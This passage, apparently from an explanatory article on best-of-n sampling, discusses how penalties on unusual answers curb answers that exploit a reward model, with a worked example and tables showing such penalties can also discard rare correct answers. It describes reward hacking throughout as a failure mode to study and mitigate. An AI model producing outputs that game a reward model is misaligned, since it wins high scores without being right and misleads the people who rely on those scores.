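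| Calibrated weights | Several models, about 200 questions with known answers | One score per model for each answer | Unreliable or reversed scores | Weights go out of date when questions or models change |

A developer could combine some of these schemes, since they have different requirements. Jinnai and colleagues point out that their term works with any proxy, including an ensemble. Combining them would not remove a flaw that is common in the base model's answers, familiar to the reward model and shared by every scorer, as a preference for long answers may be.

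### When the good answer is the unusual one

A penalty on unusual answers can do the most harm when a model seldom finds the right answer, which is also when best-of-n is most valuable. Suppose 2% of a model's answers exploit the reward model and score highest. Another 3% are right answers reached by an unusual method, and these score next highest, followed by ordinary right answers and then ordinary wrong ones. Ordinary right answers make up 35% of all answers on an easy problem and none on a hard one. The penalty in the last column is strong enough to put all unusual answers below the ordinary ones.

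| Chance of returning a right answer | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-64 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 72% | 27% | Over 99% |
| Hard problem | 28% | 24% | 0% |

The penalty works much better than reducing n on the easy problem. On the hard problem, it removes every right answer along with the exploits, and increasing n can't recover the right answers. A weaker penalty would help only if the exploits look less familiar than the unusual right answers.

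A right answer can be rare without looking unusual. If a model solves an arithmetic problem once in 50 attempts, the correct solution may read just like the wrong ones, in which case a penalty for unfamiliar text would not lower its score. The similarity term could still penalize it if the term compares final answers as well as style. Either method is more likely to treat a new proof technique or an original design as unfamiliar.

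The published experiments hardly test this. *From Curiosity to Caution* and Huang and colleagues both measured whether answers were correct, mostly on school and competition problems with well-known methods. Huang and colleagues suggest that checking whole proofs instead of final answers might show a larger difference between their algorithm and best-of-n.
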